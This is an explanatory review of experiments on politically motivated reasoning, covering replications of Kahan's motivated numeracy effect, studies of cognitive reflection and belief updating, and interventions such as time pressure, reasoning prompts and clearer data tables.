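In October 2020, Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans tables that used Kahan's numbers but were about lockdowns, face masks, vaccine side effects or the drug hydroxychloroquine (*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 2022). Democrats and Republicans read every version about equally well, and numeracy did not change this.

People did answer according to what they already thought. One table, which the researchers meant to be politically neutral, compared how often patients with covid and patients with flu had a dry cough. Across both versions of the table, 86 percent of people concluded that a dry cough was more common with covid. When the table supported this conclusion, 84 percent were right, but when it supported the opposite, only 9 percent were. This gap is far larger than any partisan gap in these experiments. Group loyalty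 doesn't depend on flu symptoms, so the gap more likely comes from what people had heard about covid.

The missing partisan gap is harder to interpret, because Maguire and colleagues had to decide in advance which answers each party would welcome. They expected Democrats to do better than Republicans on a table showing that a vaccine increased side effects, because prominent Democrats had been sceptical of a vaccine released under President Trump. If many Democrats hoped that a vaccine would be safe, the experiment would have measured their bias in the wrong direction. That objection is less convincing for masks and lockdowns, where the parties' positions were clearer.

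Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, asked 1,000 Americans for their views on gun control or skin cream before showing them the same numbers in a table or a diagram. Political identity did not have a significantly larger effect among numerate people (*p* = .23). The Bayes factor in favour of such an effect was only 1.66, too small to support a conclusion either way.

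When Yu and Opfer replaced party with each person's prior opinion on the question, Kahan's pattern appeared. Numerate people did better when the data agreed with their opinion and worse when the data contradicted it. This happened with both skin cream and guns, which suggests that people were defending an expectation rather than a political identity. Politics correlated only weakly (.24) with opinions about gun control in this sample, so party may have been a poor guide to which answer people wanted.

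Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and some of the results are odd. On the skin cream question, people were right 61 percent of the time when the data contradicted their opinion and only 37 percent of the time when the data agreed with it. On guns, they were right 52 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. So there was no overall bias towards prior opinions for numeracy to increase, and it is hard to say what the highly numerate were protecting.

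### A sample that met Kahan's conditions

Kahan and Peters argued that replications might have failed because they used small samples of easily recruited volunteers, who don't represent the range of ordinary Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand designed the experiment in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as Kahan, from a panel that the research organisation NORC selects at random from American households. They checked with one of the original researchers that the panel would be representative enough, and published their plan in advance.

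Each participant answered questions about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They gave their position on it, took a nine-question numeracy test, and read a table about cities that had or had not adopted a policy, with the same numbers as Kahan's table. Stagnaro and colleagues randomly varied which conclusion the table supported.

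People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, by almost the same amount whether the answer was welcome (an estimated effect of 0.111) or unwelcome (0.110). The estimated change in the partisan gap with numeracy was 0.002 (*P* = .94), compared with 0.093 for the gap itself. The change was also close to zero among both liberal Democrats (0.006) and conservative Republicans (−0.001).

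Stagnaro and colleagues found that numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome, whereas under Kahan's theory it should have stopped helping. The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers did not shrink as numeracy rose, so the result doesn't support the hope that skill removes bias either.

The results varied between issues. On gun control, the subject of Kahan's original experiment, the less numerate half of participants were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics, while the more numerate half were only 2 points more accurate. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = .089). Only the tax question showed a pattern like Kahan's, and that was not significant either (*P* = .069). With five issues, one or two results this close to significance are unsurprising. The gun control result is also weaker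 evidence than the study as a whole, because it comes from only about 470 people, compared with about 550 who read a gun table in Kahan's experiment.

Stagnaro and colleagues also tested whether prior beliefs explained the bias. People were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer agreed with what they already believed about the policy. After adjusting for this, political identity still made a difference of 8.1 points. This supports the view that something besides belief, perhaps what people want to be true, affects how they read the numbers. That inference depends on how well the questions measured beliefs, because any part of a belief that the questions missed could appear as an effect of politics. Numerate people did not rely on their prior beliefs more than others did (0.007, *P* = .80), so the pattern that Yu and Opfer found did not appear here.

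| Study | People | Subject of the table | Did the partisan gap grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Gun control | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Gun control | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 | Climate change | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Immigration | No |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 | Gun control | Not in general |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 | Covid | No, and there was no gap |
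| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 | Gun control | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Five issues | No |

Two of the three studies that found a growing gap came from Kahan's own group, and the third is the smallest in the table. The simplest explanation is that the original effect was partly luck, since the estimate was 20 points with a margin of 16, and the true effect could be much smaller. Alternatively, numeracy may widen the gap only on certain issues or at certain times. But a theory about reasoning in general should not depend so heavily on the issue, and Kahan's best case, gun control in the United States, was among those that failed to replicate.

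### Liberals and conservatives

There is stronger evidence that the average person is biased than that numeracy affects the bias. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Peter Ditto and colleagues, covered 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was the same except for whether it suited their politics. The bias, measured as the correlation between how welcome the information was and how favourably people judged it, was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, which is practically the same.

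A correlation of about .245 corresponds to a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups' average ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of people who see the welcome version will rate it above the average rating for the unwelcome version. This is a moderate effect, and the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal.

Jonathan Baron and the political psychologist John Jost criticised the meta-analysis in the same year, partly because most of the experiments cannot separate bias from a sensible use of prior beliefs, so the average may count some reasonable judgments as biased. The similarity between the two sides is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on researchers having picked issues that threaten liberals and conservatives equally, and nobody has an independent measure of how threatening an issue is. Kahan's ratings of the CRT do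 show similar effects on the two sides. Liberals marked the test down by 0.86 points when it favoured the other side and conservatives by 0.75, a difference well within chance.

### Why one table cannot show who is biased

These experiments are good evidence that a group is biased, but like any comparison between people who saw different versions, they don't show which members are biased.

Suppose that 50 percent of people are right when the answer is welcome and 41 percent when it is unwelcome, a gap close to the one that Stagnaro and colleagues found. Each person would be right on both versions, on neither, on the welcome one only, or on the unwelcome one only. The 9-point gap is the share who would be right only on the welcome version minus the share who would be right only on the unwelcome one. This gap could arise if 9 percent of people follow their politics and the other 91 percent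 would do equally well on either version. It could also arise if 50 percent would be right only on the welcome version and 41 percent only on the unwelcome one, and many people in both groups might just be guessing.

Each person's bias could be measured by giving them many tables, half with results they welcome, and comparing how many of each kind they read correctly. This score would be very noisy because each table gives only a right or wrong answer. Someone might have a 55 percent chance of reading a welcome table correctly and a 45 percent chance with an unwelcome one. Over ten tables of each kind, they would get one more welcome table right on average, but chance would typically move the difference by about two, so two people with the same bias could easily get quite different scores.

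People answering a long series of these questions would also learn to compare rates, so some of their later answers would measure how quickly they had learned. In Yu and Opfer's experiment, 43 percent of people who began with the table read it correctly, compared with 50 percent of those who had first seen the same numbers as a diagram.

Researchers can compare groups, for example by testing whether the gap is wider among numerate people, but they can randomly assign only the tables, not numeracy. Numerate people may follow politics more closely or have firmer opinions, so even if Kahan's pattern had held up, it would not have shown that skill with numbers causes bias. For the same reason, a gap that is the same at every level of numeracy could hide two effects that cancel out, such as better checking and stronger convictions.

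Numeracy is also closer to cognitive ability than to cognitive style, although the scale in Kahan's table experiment included the CRT problems. Kahan and colleagues accepted that some disposition might protect people against politically motivated reasoning, but thought it was probably rare and distinct from numeracy, scientific knowledge and performance on the CRT.

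## Studies of how people judge news and update beliefs

Kahan's theory offers an explanation for a pattern in American opinion surveys, in which Democrats and Republicans disagree about many factual questions and the most educated and reflective among them often disagree most. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) lists surveys showing this pattern on the dangers of climate change and fracking, the safety of vaccines, human evolution, and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* (Yilmaz and Ståhl, 2025), a review of the evidence, reports that the most reflective liberals were more likely than other liberals to believe in the risks of climate change, while the most reflective conservatives were less likely than other conservatives to believe in them.

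### Why a wider gap need not mean more bias

These surveys compare people's opinions at one moment but don't record how they formed them. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) points out that two people who disagree may have started with different beliefs, received different news, or distorted the news they received. Only the last is biased reasoning.

Suppose four people put the probability that fracking is dangerous at 50 percent and update by Bayes's rule on each article they read. Each article is twice as likely to reach its conclusion if that conclusion is true as if it is false. A reflective Democrat reads five independent articles that conclude fracking is dangerous and ends at 97 percent. A reflective Republican reads five that conclude it is safe and ends at 3 percent. A less curious Democrat and Republican read one article each and end at two thirds and one third. The reflective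 pair are now 94 points apart and the other pair only 33, although all four weighed their articles correctly. The reflective pair may have read only one side because they wanted its conclusion to be true, or because of the influence of their family, friends or local newspaper.

Yilmaz and Ståhl's own surveys suggest that the pattern also depends on what people value. They asked 470 Americans how important it was to them to base their beliefs on logic and evidence. Among conservatives who cared little about this, reflective people were less likely than others to accept scientific claims such as evolution and global warming, but among conservatives who cared a lot, they were more likely to. In a second survey, of 512 people, how much people valued logic and evidence no longer clearly changed the link between reflection and these beliefs, so the result is tentative.

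### Measuring belief before and after the evidence

Most experiments on whether people treat evidence unfairly show them evidence and ask how convincing it is, but the answer can be misleading. Tappin and colleagues point out that in Kunda's caffeine study, women who drank a lot of coffee doubted an article about its dangers but still substantially raised their estimate of their own risk of disease. A researcher who looked only at their opinion of the article would have concluded that they had resisted the news.

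Checking whether opinions moved is also not enough to show bias. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had people read arguments for and against gun control or affirmative action, and found that those who knew most about politics tended to hold more extreme opinions afterwards. But Taber and Lodge had no standard for how far an unbiased reader's opinion should have moved, so they couldn't say whether the well-informed readers' opinions had moved too far.

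Tappin and colleagues therefore measured each person's belief before seeing the evidence, the strength of the evidence, and the person's belief afterwards. They could use the first two to calculate the Bayesian benchmark and compare it with the person's final belief. This method allows for Democrats and Republicans starting with different beliefs.

Researchers showed 501 American adults 16 political claims, half of them favourable to each party and half of them true. One true claim was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. People rated the probability that each claim was true from 0 to 100, then saw the word TRUE or FALSE. The researchers told them that this signal was right two times out of three. After all 16 claims, people rated each one again, without a reminder of their first rating or of the signal. Someone who began at 60 percent and saw TRUE should have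 ended at 75, so a final rating of 80 was five points too high.

People with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) ended closer to the benchmark. Between two people with different scores, the higher scorer was closer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Kahan's view implies instead that high scorers should show the most political bias, updating too much after welcome signals and too little after unwelcome ones.

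High scorers changed their beliefs more than low scorers after welcome signals and less after unwelcome ones, which looked like support for Kahan. But high scorers were near the benchmark for both kinds of signal. Low scorers changed their beliefs too little after welcome signals and too much after unwelcome ones, as if they were biased against their own party.

Tappin and colleagues doubt that low scorers were biased against their own side. They think it more likely that these people gave more erratic answers. A partisan who starts at 85 percent on a welcome claim can move up only 15 points but down 85, so careless second answers will tend to be lower, whatever the signal.

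Because careless answers could also have produced the main result, the researchers repeated the experiment with the signals hidden. High scorers were then no closer to the benchmark than other participants, so their advantage in the original experiment must have come from how they used the signals.

The researchers had also assumed that everyone believed the signals were right two times out of three. In another experiment, they told 1,004 people only that the signals were right more often than not, asked them to estimate how often, and calculated each person's benchmark from that estimate. People now updated their beliefs much less than they should have, but high scorers again came closer to the benchmark, and they treated welcome and unwelcome signals about equally.

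These experiments are good evidence that reflection does not generally make people more biased, but weaker evidence that it makes them less biased, because the participants as a whole showed little political bias for reflection to reduce. None of the claims concerned an issue as entrenched as gun control. High scorers may also have been better at remembering a signal they had seen several minutes earlier, which would bring them closer to the benchmark without making them less biased.

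### Leaning on beliefs or on a party

Tappin and colleagues suggest another explanation for the earlier experiments that seemed to support Kahan. Partisans differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties, and reflective people may rely more on their specific beliefs about an issue, not on their party. For example, a reflective conservative who has read a lot about gun laws and formed detailed opinions will doubt a study that contradicts those opinions more than a conservative who has hardly thought about the subject.

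Yilmaz and Ståhl call this a "cold" explanation because it doesn't require anyone to want a particular answer. It would also explain why reflective partisans diverge when they judge the same study. The evidence is mixed. Yu and Opfer found that numerate people relied more on their prior opinions when reading tables, but Stagnaro and colleagues, with a larger sample, found that they did not.

### Messages that teach an unbiased reader nothing

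Thaler removed the influence of prior beliefs with an unusual kind of message. The experiment, in June 2018, had these steps:

1. People answered a factual question with a number. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, when it was 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. People had to choose a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, and earned more for good guesses.
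2. They then read a message which said that the correct answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came from one of two sources, which the computer picked at random. "True News" always told the truth and "Fake News" always told the opposite.
3. People did not know which source had sent the message. They rated the chance that it was True News, from 0 to 10 out of 10, and earned more for accurate ratings.

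A Republican might guess that the murder rate is 60 and then read that the answer is greater. True News would send this message only if the rate were above 60, and Fake News only if it were below 60. The Republican thinks each of these possibilities is 50 percent likely, so the message is equally probable from either source, and they should trust it exactly as much as they would have trusted the opposite message. If they trust "greater" more, their prior belief about the murder rate can't be the reason, because their guess already reflects it.

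The main analysis covers 897 people who preferred one party to the other. On political topics, they rated messages favouring their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages favouring the other party. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics, including climate change, refugees and racial discrimination. Thaler also asked about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted welcome political messages about 4 points more than neutral ones, and unwelcome political messages about 5 points less. A repeat of the study a year later, with new participants, gave the same main results.

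People also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics, but they did not trust it more on neutral topics. The correct answer to the murder question was 53, so a Republican who guessed 60 was already wrong in the direction that suited the party, and a Fake News message would put the rate higher still.

The bias affected beliefs as well as ratings. Half the participants could change their guess after reading the message, and they followed the message more often when it suited their party. This difference almost disappeared when Thaler controlled for how much they trusted each message, which suggests that they changed their minds because they trusted it.

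This is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than most experiments provide, but it depends on people's first guesses being honest and careful. By Bayes's rule, unbiased people would also show a gap of 9 points if they thought there was a 54.5 percent chance that the answer lay on their party's side of their guess. Some people may have guessed quickly, then remembered more facts that favoured their party when they saw the question again. Thaler found that people spent about 14.7 seconds on the page whether or not the message was welcome, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because a second look could affect their opinion equally after either message.

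Thaler also tested whether the gap varied between people. The estimated gap was about 4 points for someone with almost no preference between the parties and about 14 for someone who rated one party at 100 and the other at 0. Education, age, income, sex, race and religion each changed the gap by less than 3 points. The experiment did not include a CRT, so it gives no direct evidence about reflection. It also can't separate how biased people are from how much they care. A Democrat who trusts both messages about refugees equally may be fair-minded, or may not care which one is true.

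### Headlines and reflection

Earlier work by Pennycook and Rand found that people with high CRT scores were less likely to believe false headlines, including those that suited their party. But many false headlines are so implausible that hardly anyone could defend them. In *Beyond "fake news"*, Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which describe real events in a misleading, one-sided way. One began "Trump Says Stupid Things On Fox" and referred to a real interview, but did not report what Trump had said.

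The researchers showed 1,973 Americans ten true, ten false and ten hyperpartisan headlines. Half of each kind favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Participants also took a seven-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). The researchers randomly assigned them either to say whether each headline described a real event "in an accurate and unbiased way" or to say whether they would share it online. They kept the tasks separate because people who have just judged a headline's accuracy become more careful about sharing it.

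Ross and colleagues found no evidence that people who score high on tests of reflection accept more false or hyperpartisan headlines that favour their party, as we would expect if they used their skill to defend their side. In most comparisons, high scorers were better at telling true headlines from false or hyperpartisan ones, and they were not worse in any. The results for sharing were similar.

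This counts against Kahan's prediction, but it doesn't show that high scorers are more even-handed. The signal detection studies showed that someone can be good at recognising misleading headlines and still be more willing to believe headlines that favour their own side.

Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, tested whether motivated reasoning is linked to cognitive reflection and to inhibitory control, the ability to stop oneself from making an automatic response. They had 504 people in the United Kingdom rate 4,963 news messages, about ten each, and found motivated reasoning on several political and non-political topics. The dataset, *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), lists a Go/No-Go task, in which people typically press a key for most signals but must hold back for a few.

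The links with bias were probably small. On political topics, reflection was more likely to be linked to less bias than to more. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive. Each person gave only about ten ratings, which makes individual bias hard to measure, so the true link with reflection could be somewhat larger than the observed one. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a strong tendency for reflective people to be more biased.

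### The Vienna news quiz

*Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that uses each person's own opinion on each issue. In the study, 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom took a 16-question quiz on immigration, climate change, inequality, and a "science" category that included public health and conspiracy theories. Every question had two possible answers. On each topic, half the correct answers suited one side and half the other.

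A separate survey of opinions showed which side, if any, each person was on. For example, one question asked whether Muslims make up more than 20 percent of the UK population. The correct answer is no, which is welcome to a supporter of immigration and unwelcome to an opponent. The measure is then

motivated reasoning = percentage correct when the truth suits the person − percentage correct when it does not.

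People were right about 58 percent of the time when the truth suited them and 40.5 percent when it didn't, an average gap of about 18 points. The quiz was very hard, with an average score of 50.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. The results are almost exactly what we would expect if people answered 18 percent of the questions according to their opinions and guessed the rest.

As with other bias scores, honest prior beliefs could produce this gap. Cefala and colleagues' theoretical model makes the same predictions whether people want an answer to be true or expect it to be, and they take no position on which matters more. Thaler's design is better for detecting whether people want an answer to be true.

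They measured cognitive ability with a short test of visual puzzles, which they call an IQ score, and also recorded education. People who did better on the puzzles answered more questions correctly, by about one percentage point for each extra puzzle solved. This was equally true for welcome and unwelcome answers, so the gap between them stayed the same. Stagnaro and colleagues found the same with numeracy. By topic, however, the results varied:

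| Topic | Change in the gap for each extra puzzle solved (0 to 12) | Change in the gap for each extra level of education (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +0.7 points | +4.1 points |
| Climate change | +0.7 points | −0.9 points |
| Immigration | +0.4 points | −4.5 points |
| Inequality | −1.4 points | −0.3 points |

Only three of these changes were significant at the 5 percent level: those for education on science and immigration, and for puzzle scores on inequality. Cefala and colleagues emphasise science, where educated people had the larger gap. They found that people with higher ability had stronger opinions on science, and suggest that the topic matters more to their identity. But education reduced the gap on immigration by about as much as it increased the gap on science, so the results don't show that education generally makes people more biased.

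Uneven questions, also a problem in Stolp and colleagues' test, might explain part of both effects. For example, suppose the questions whose answers suit supporters of mainstream science were easier. If educated people are more often supporters, they would have a larger average gap whether or not they reason differently. The researchers did not adjust for which side a person was on in this comparison.

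Participants then retook the quiz, this time seeing their original answer to each question and a report of the correct answer, which they knew was right 75 percent of the time. Since their own answers were right only about half the time, most people should have switched whenever the report disagreed with them. They switched only 31 percent of the time, and the average score rose to only 58 percent. They were 3.6 percentage points less likely to switch when it meant giving up a welcome answer for an unwelcome one. This bias was small compared with their general reluctance to change an answer.

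People who did better on the puzzles switched answers more often. On science, they also showed a larger difference between giving up welcome and unwelcome answers, but this was only borderline (*p* = .056) in one analysis of 789 people. The result became much stronger when the researchers left out everyone whose difference ran against their own opinions. The second analysis is hard to trust because people who switch more often will show larger differences by chance, in both directions, and leaving out one direction makes chance look like bias.

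Cefala and colleagues think that motivated reasoning is stronger on harder questions. They cite a study by Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat that used an easier news quiz and found an effect of about 2 points instead of 18. This is to be expected, because people who know the answer don't need to rely on their opinions. The difficulty of the questions may also help explain why researchers disagree about whether reflection reduces bias. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* points out that the evidence that reflection helps comes mainly from sensational or human-interest stories, while the evidence that it increases bias comes from arguments about policy. Reflective people may easily see through an absurd headline, whichever party it favours, but have much less of an advantage when the facts are obscure and they have to decide whom to believe.

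## Experiments that change how much people think

People who score high on tests of reflection also tend to know more and hold different opinions, so a correlation between their scores and their bias can't show what reflecting does. Researchers can instead change how much people think, by hurrying a randomly chosen group, prompting people to reason, or doing part of the reasoning for them. Hurried partisans should disagree more about the same evidence if reflection corrects bias, and less if Kahan is right that careful thinkers use their skill to defend their group.

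### Time pressure

In 2019, researchers in Sweden gave 1,211 people tables like Kahan's, in which a glance at the numbers suggests the wrong answer. In one table, crime had fallen in communities that received refugees. In another, companies with gender quotas had performed worse than those without. A third table, about a skin lotion, was not political. Some people had 45 seconds for each table and the others had as long as they liked.

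People who felt more like Swedes than "world citizens" were 14 percentage points less likely than the others to read the refugee table correctly, and people who valued equality above free choice in the labour market were 13 points less likely to read the quota table correctly. Neither division made a difference on the lotion table. Hurried people did worse on both political tables, but the gaps between the groups shrank only slightly, which could easily be chance.

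This is weak evidence against both predictions. People with no time limit took a median of 56 seconds, so many would have met the deadline anyway. Hurried people may also guess more, which narrows the gap between any two groups. The results for numeracy were no clearer. Among numerate people, the gap between the groups was smaller on refugees and larger on quotas.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, restricted thinking more severely. About 600 people judged 16 political headlines twice each. The first time, they had seven seconds to say whether the headline was accurate, while also remembering a pattern of five dots. Then they saw the headline again, with no deadline and no dots, and could change their answer.

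Bago and colleagues found that thinking again cut the odds that people would accept a false headline by about a third but didn't change how likely they were to accept a true one. People were also more likely to accept headlines that suited their party, and this bias was about as strong in their considered answers as in their quick ones. The team concluded that deliberation helps people form accurate beliefs but doesn't affect partisan bias.

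The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first. In the quick answers, the odds of accepting a false headline were about 1.23 times as high if it suited the person's party than if it didn't. The ratio was almost the same in the considered answers, but given the margin of error for the change, it could have been anywhere from about 1.05 to 1.45. So thinking could have removed most of the bias on false headlines or nearly doubled it.

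Another 400 people judged each headline once, with no restrictions. Compared with them, hurried people were less willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party, but just as willing to believe those that suited their own. Hurrying people therefore seems to have widened the partisan gap on true news, which favours the view that reflection corrects bias. However, Bago and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the result was only just significant (*p* = .035).

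Other researchers have found the same effect on accuracy. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, people judged real headlines on their phones during the day, and those with only seven seconds to read rated false news as more accurate. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people had six seconds per headline and lost their bonus if they were late. They became worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more or less likely to call headlines true overall. Neither result shows whether people became more lenient towards their own side.

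### More time with climate arguments

Arguments about the climate are harder to judge than absurd headlines, because most people can't check the data themselves. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, asked Americans how far they agreed with six arguments, three for human-caused warming and three against it. Some people had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a dot pattern, while others could take their time. They ran two studies, the first with 1,007 people.

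The researchers also asked people what they already believed about climate change. These beliefs correlated with party at only .34 and .44 in the two studies, and most Republicans accepted that humans cause warming. People with time to think seemed to rely more on their party, but that effect disappeared once the researchers took these prior beliefs into account. Party still affected people's ratings, by about 10 points in the first study and 6 in the second, but time to think changed this by only about one point in either study. The *p*-values imply margins of error of about 7 and 9 points on that change, so a modest change is possible.

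Having time to think made people rely more on what they already believed. When they could take their time, people who accepted climate change agreed with the sceptical arguments about 8 points less, while those who denied it agreed 10 to 13 points more. Among Republicans alone, deniers agreed about 14 points more and those who accepted climate change about 6 points less.

This result counts against the idea that people use careful thought mainly to defend their party's positions. It also weakens the hope that asking people to think harder will bring them closer to the scientific consensus, since thinking more moved the deniers further from it. Bago and colleagues accept that their experiment can't show whether the deniers were relying honestly on their beliefs or using the extra time to find excuses for them.

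Bago and colleagues prefer the first explanation, partly because of how familiar the arguments were. Time to think had no effect on the arguments for human-caused warming, which another 4,733 people had rated as more familiar than the sceptical ones (53 against 42 out of 100). Across all the arguments, it strengthened the influence of prior beliefs most when the argument was unfamiliar. Bago and colleagues reason that people have stronger beliefs about familiar arguments and should defend them harder, so a wish to defend beliefs would have strengthened that influence most for familiar arguments. This is not very convincing, because people who have met an argument before may already know a reply to it. They could defend their belief within 28 seconds and would need extra time only for new arguments.

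A talk at a psychology conference in Budapest in June 2025, listed as SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), announced a replication of this experiment with less risk of a biased sample, followed by a second experiment that manipulates motivated reasoning itself. If people with the same prior beliefs but different wishes respond differently to extra time, the second experiment could separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs, which the original could not. The announcement gave no results.

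### Prompts to reason

Researchers can also set no time limit and instead tell people how to think. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) reports four experiments with 3,884 people in total. Before judging headlines, some people read that reason leads to good decisions and that they should rely on it. Others read the same about emotion, and in three of the experiments a control group read neither.

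People told to rely on emotion rated false headlines at 2.32 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.20 in the control group. People told to rely on reason did not differ significantly from the control group, and no prompt changed ratings of true headlines. The prompts also did not significantly change how much people favoured headlines that suited their party (*p* = .34).

The reason prompt may have failed because it asked people to do what they thought they were doing already. The control group rated their use of reason at 3.90 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the people told to use reason rated theirs at 4.14. The emotion prompt changed this rating much more, lowering it to 2.91. But its effect on belief was small, and some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the fourth experiment, which used a different panel of participants, none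 of the prompts had any effect. Martel and colleagues found that these people had followed the prompts less closely.

Telling people to consider a particular alternative is more precise than telling them to use reason. Ballarini and Sloman did this in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, the small study of students that Kahan criticised. Before answering, some students had to choose which of several interpretations best explained the data. For a table about gun control, the correct interpretation compared the ratios of cities where crime fell to cities where it rose, and the others used the tempting shortcuts.

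The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results fell from 25 points to 3 among the more numerate students, and from 26 to 11 among the less numerate. The more numerate students' accuracy rose from 43 to 68 percent, so they seem to have recognised the right method when they saw it. The less numerate students' accuracy fell from 28 to 13 percent, and their gap narrowed mainly because they now got nearly every answer wrong. These figures are rough because there were so few students. About a third of the more numerate students who saw the interpretations suspected something about the study's purpose, and some guessed that it was about bias.

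Open-ended research does not seem to have helped either. In the British study of immigration tables by Connor and colleagues, people first spent ten minutes reading about the topic, either on a website that links articles to rebuttals of them or by searching however they liked. The website group read the table no more accurately than the other group (*p* = .53), although some people had trouble getting the website to work. Everyone did some research, so the experiment can't show whether research is better than none. Overall accuracy was 43 percent, close to the 41 percent in Kahan's original experiment.

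### Making the data easier to read

If people fall back on their opinions to avoid doing sums, they should do so less when somebody does the sums for them. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested this with invented data about whether German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms saw more or less support for Islamic extremism. One version of the table had these numbers:

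| | Support rose | Support fell |
|---|---|---|
| Towns that relaxed the rules | 181 | 61 |
| Towns that did not | 87 | 17 |

In one table, support for extremism fell in 25 percent of the towns that relaxed the rules and in 16 percent of the others, so the correct answer was that relaxing the rules went with less extremism. Other participants saw a table with the opposite result or one about a skin cream. Everyone answered once without help, then saw the same table again with help.

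In the first experiment, with 974 people in the United Kingdom, the help was a written explanation below the table, which gave the calculation and the resulting percentages. In the second, with 1,004 people, Gustafsson and colleagues put the percentages in the table, next to the raw numbers. They measured ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which includes statements about harsher punishment and obedience to God's laws. The main analyses cover only the people with unusually high or low scores, 323 in the first experiment and 317 in the second. About half of them saw the prayer-room table.

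Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that the explanation reduced the bias only slightly, while the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. They suggest that many people didn't read the explanation carefully. The bias didn't change significantly between the two attempts in the first experiment (*p* = .53), but it did in the second (*p* = .013).

Comparing the gaps directly makes the two experiments look more alike. This table shows how many percentage points more often people read the prayer-room data correctly when the result suited their ideology. The second-attempt figures for the written explanation are calculated from the first-attempt figures and the averages over both attempts.

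| Help at the second attempt | Ideology score | Gap at first attempt | Gap at second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | Low | 18 | 14 |
| Written explanation | High | 23 | 9 |
| Percentages in the table | Low | 19 | 13 |
| Percentages in the table | High | 33 | 2 |

On average, the gap fell from about 21 points to 11 with the explanation, and from about 26 to 8 with the percentages. The percentages probably helped more, but the explanation seems to have helped too. Each gap compares two groups of about 40 people, so chance alone could move it by 20 points. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much better one kind of help is than the other.

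The clearest improvement was among people with high scores who saw the unwelcome result in the second experiment. Of these, 31 percent read it correctly without help, and 62 percent did when given the percentages. Their accuracy on the welcome result stayed at 64 percent. If they had improved just from seeing the same problem twice, that accuracy should have risen too. But no group saw the table twice without help, so practice may explain part of the change.

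Numerate people also seem to have saved effort. In the first experiment, they read the skin cream table correctly 89 percent of the time and the prayer-room table 68 percent of the time, although the sums were equally hard. Their partisan gap was no wider than other people's. Many of them probably had an opinion about prayer rooms and answered from it without calculating.

Other attempts to simplify data have had mixed results. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues, who gave people a forecast that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher numbers were more likely, and opponents the lower ones. This difference shrank substantially when people saw a picture showing that numbers in the middle of the range were the most likely.

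Baker and colleagues, by contrast, made the numbers in a table like Kahan's easier to compare, and the bias shrank only slightly. Gustafsson and colleagues think this was because people still had to work out proportions. That explanation doesn't fit the example they give, in which one group split 20 to 10 and the other 15 to 15. Both groups had 30 members, so people could compare the raw numbers directly.

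Yu and Opfer drew each row of the table as a line, shaded to show what share of the cities or patients had improved. Accuracy rose from 43 to 56 percent, about equally for gun control and skin cream, so the lines made people better at reading data without making them noticeably less partisan. However, there was little overall bias in that study for the lines to remove.

### Saved effort and wishes

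These experiments suggest that a good part of the bias in reading tables comes from people trying to save effort. When the table included the percentages, the average gap fell by about 70 percent. People who disliked the answer mostly accepted it, even though someone determined to protect a belief could have ignored the percentages as easily as the raw numbers. The remaining gap of about 8 points could be due to wishful thinking, honest expectations or chance.

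But saving effort explains only why people stop calculating, not why they then choose the answer that suits their side more often than the one that doesn't. Gustafsson and colleagues say their experiments can't show whether a wish or a prior belief causes this, though they think motivated reasoning, such as choosing agreeable news, must have shaped many of the prior beliefs.

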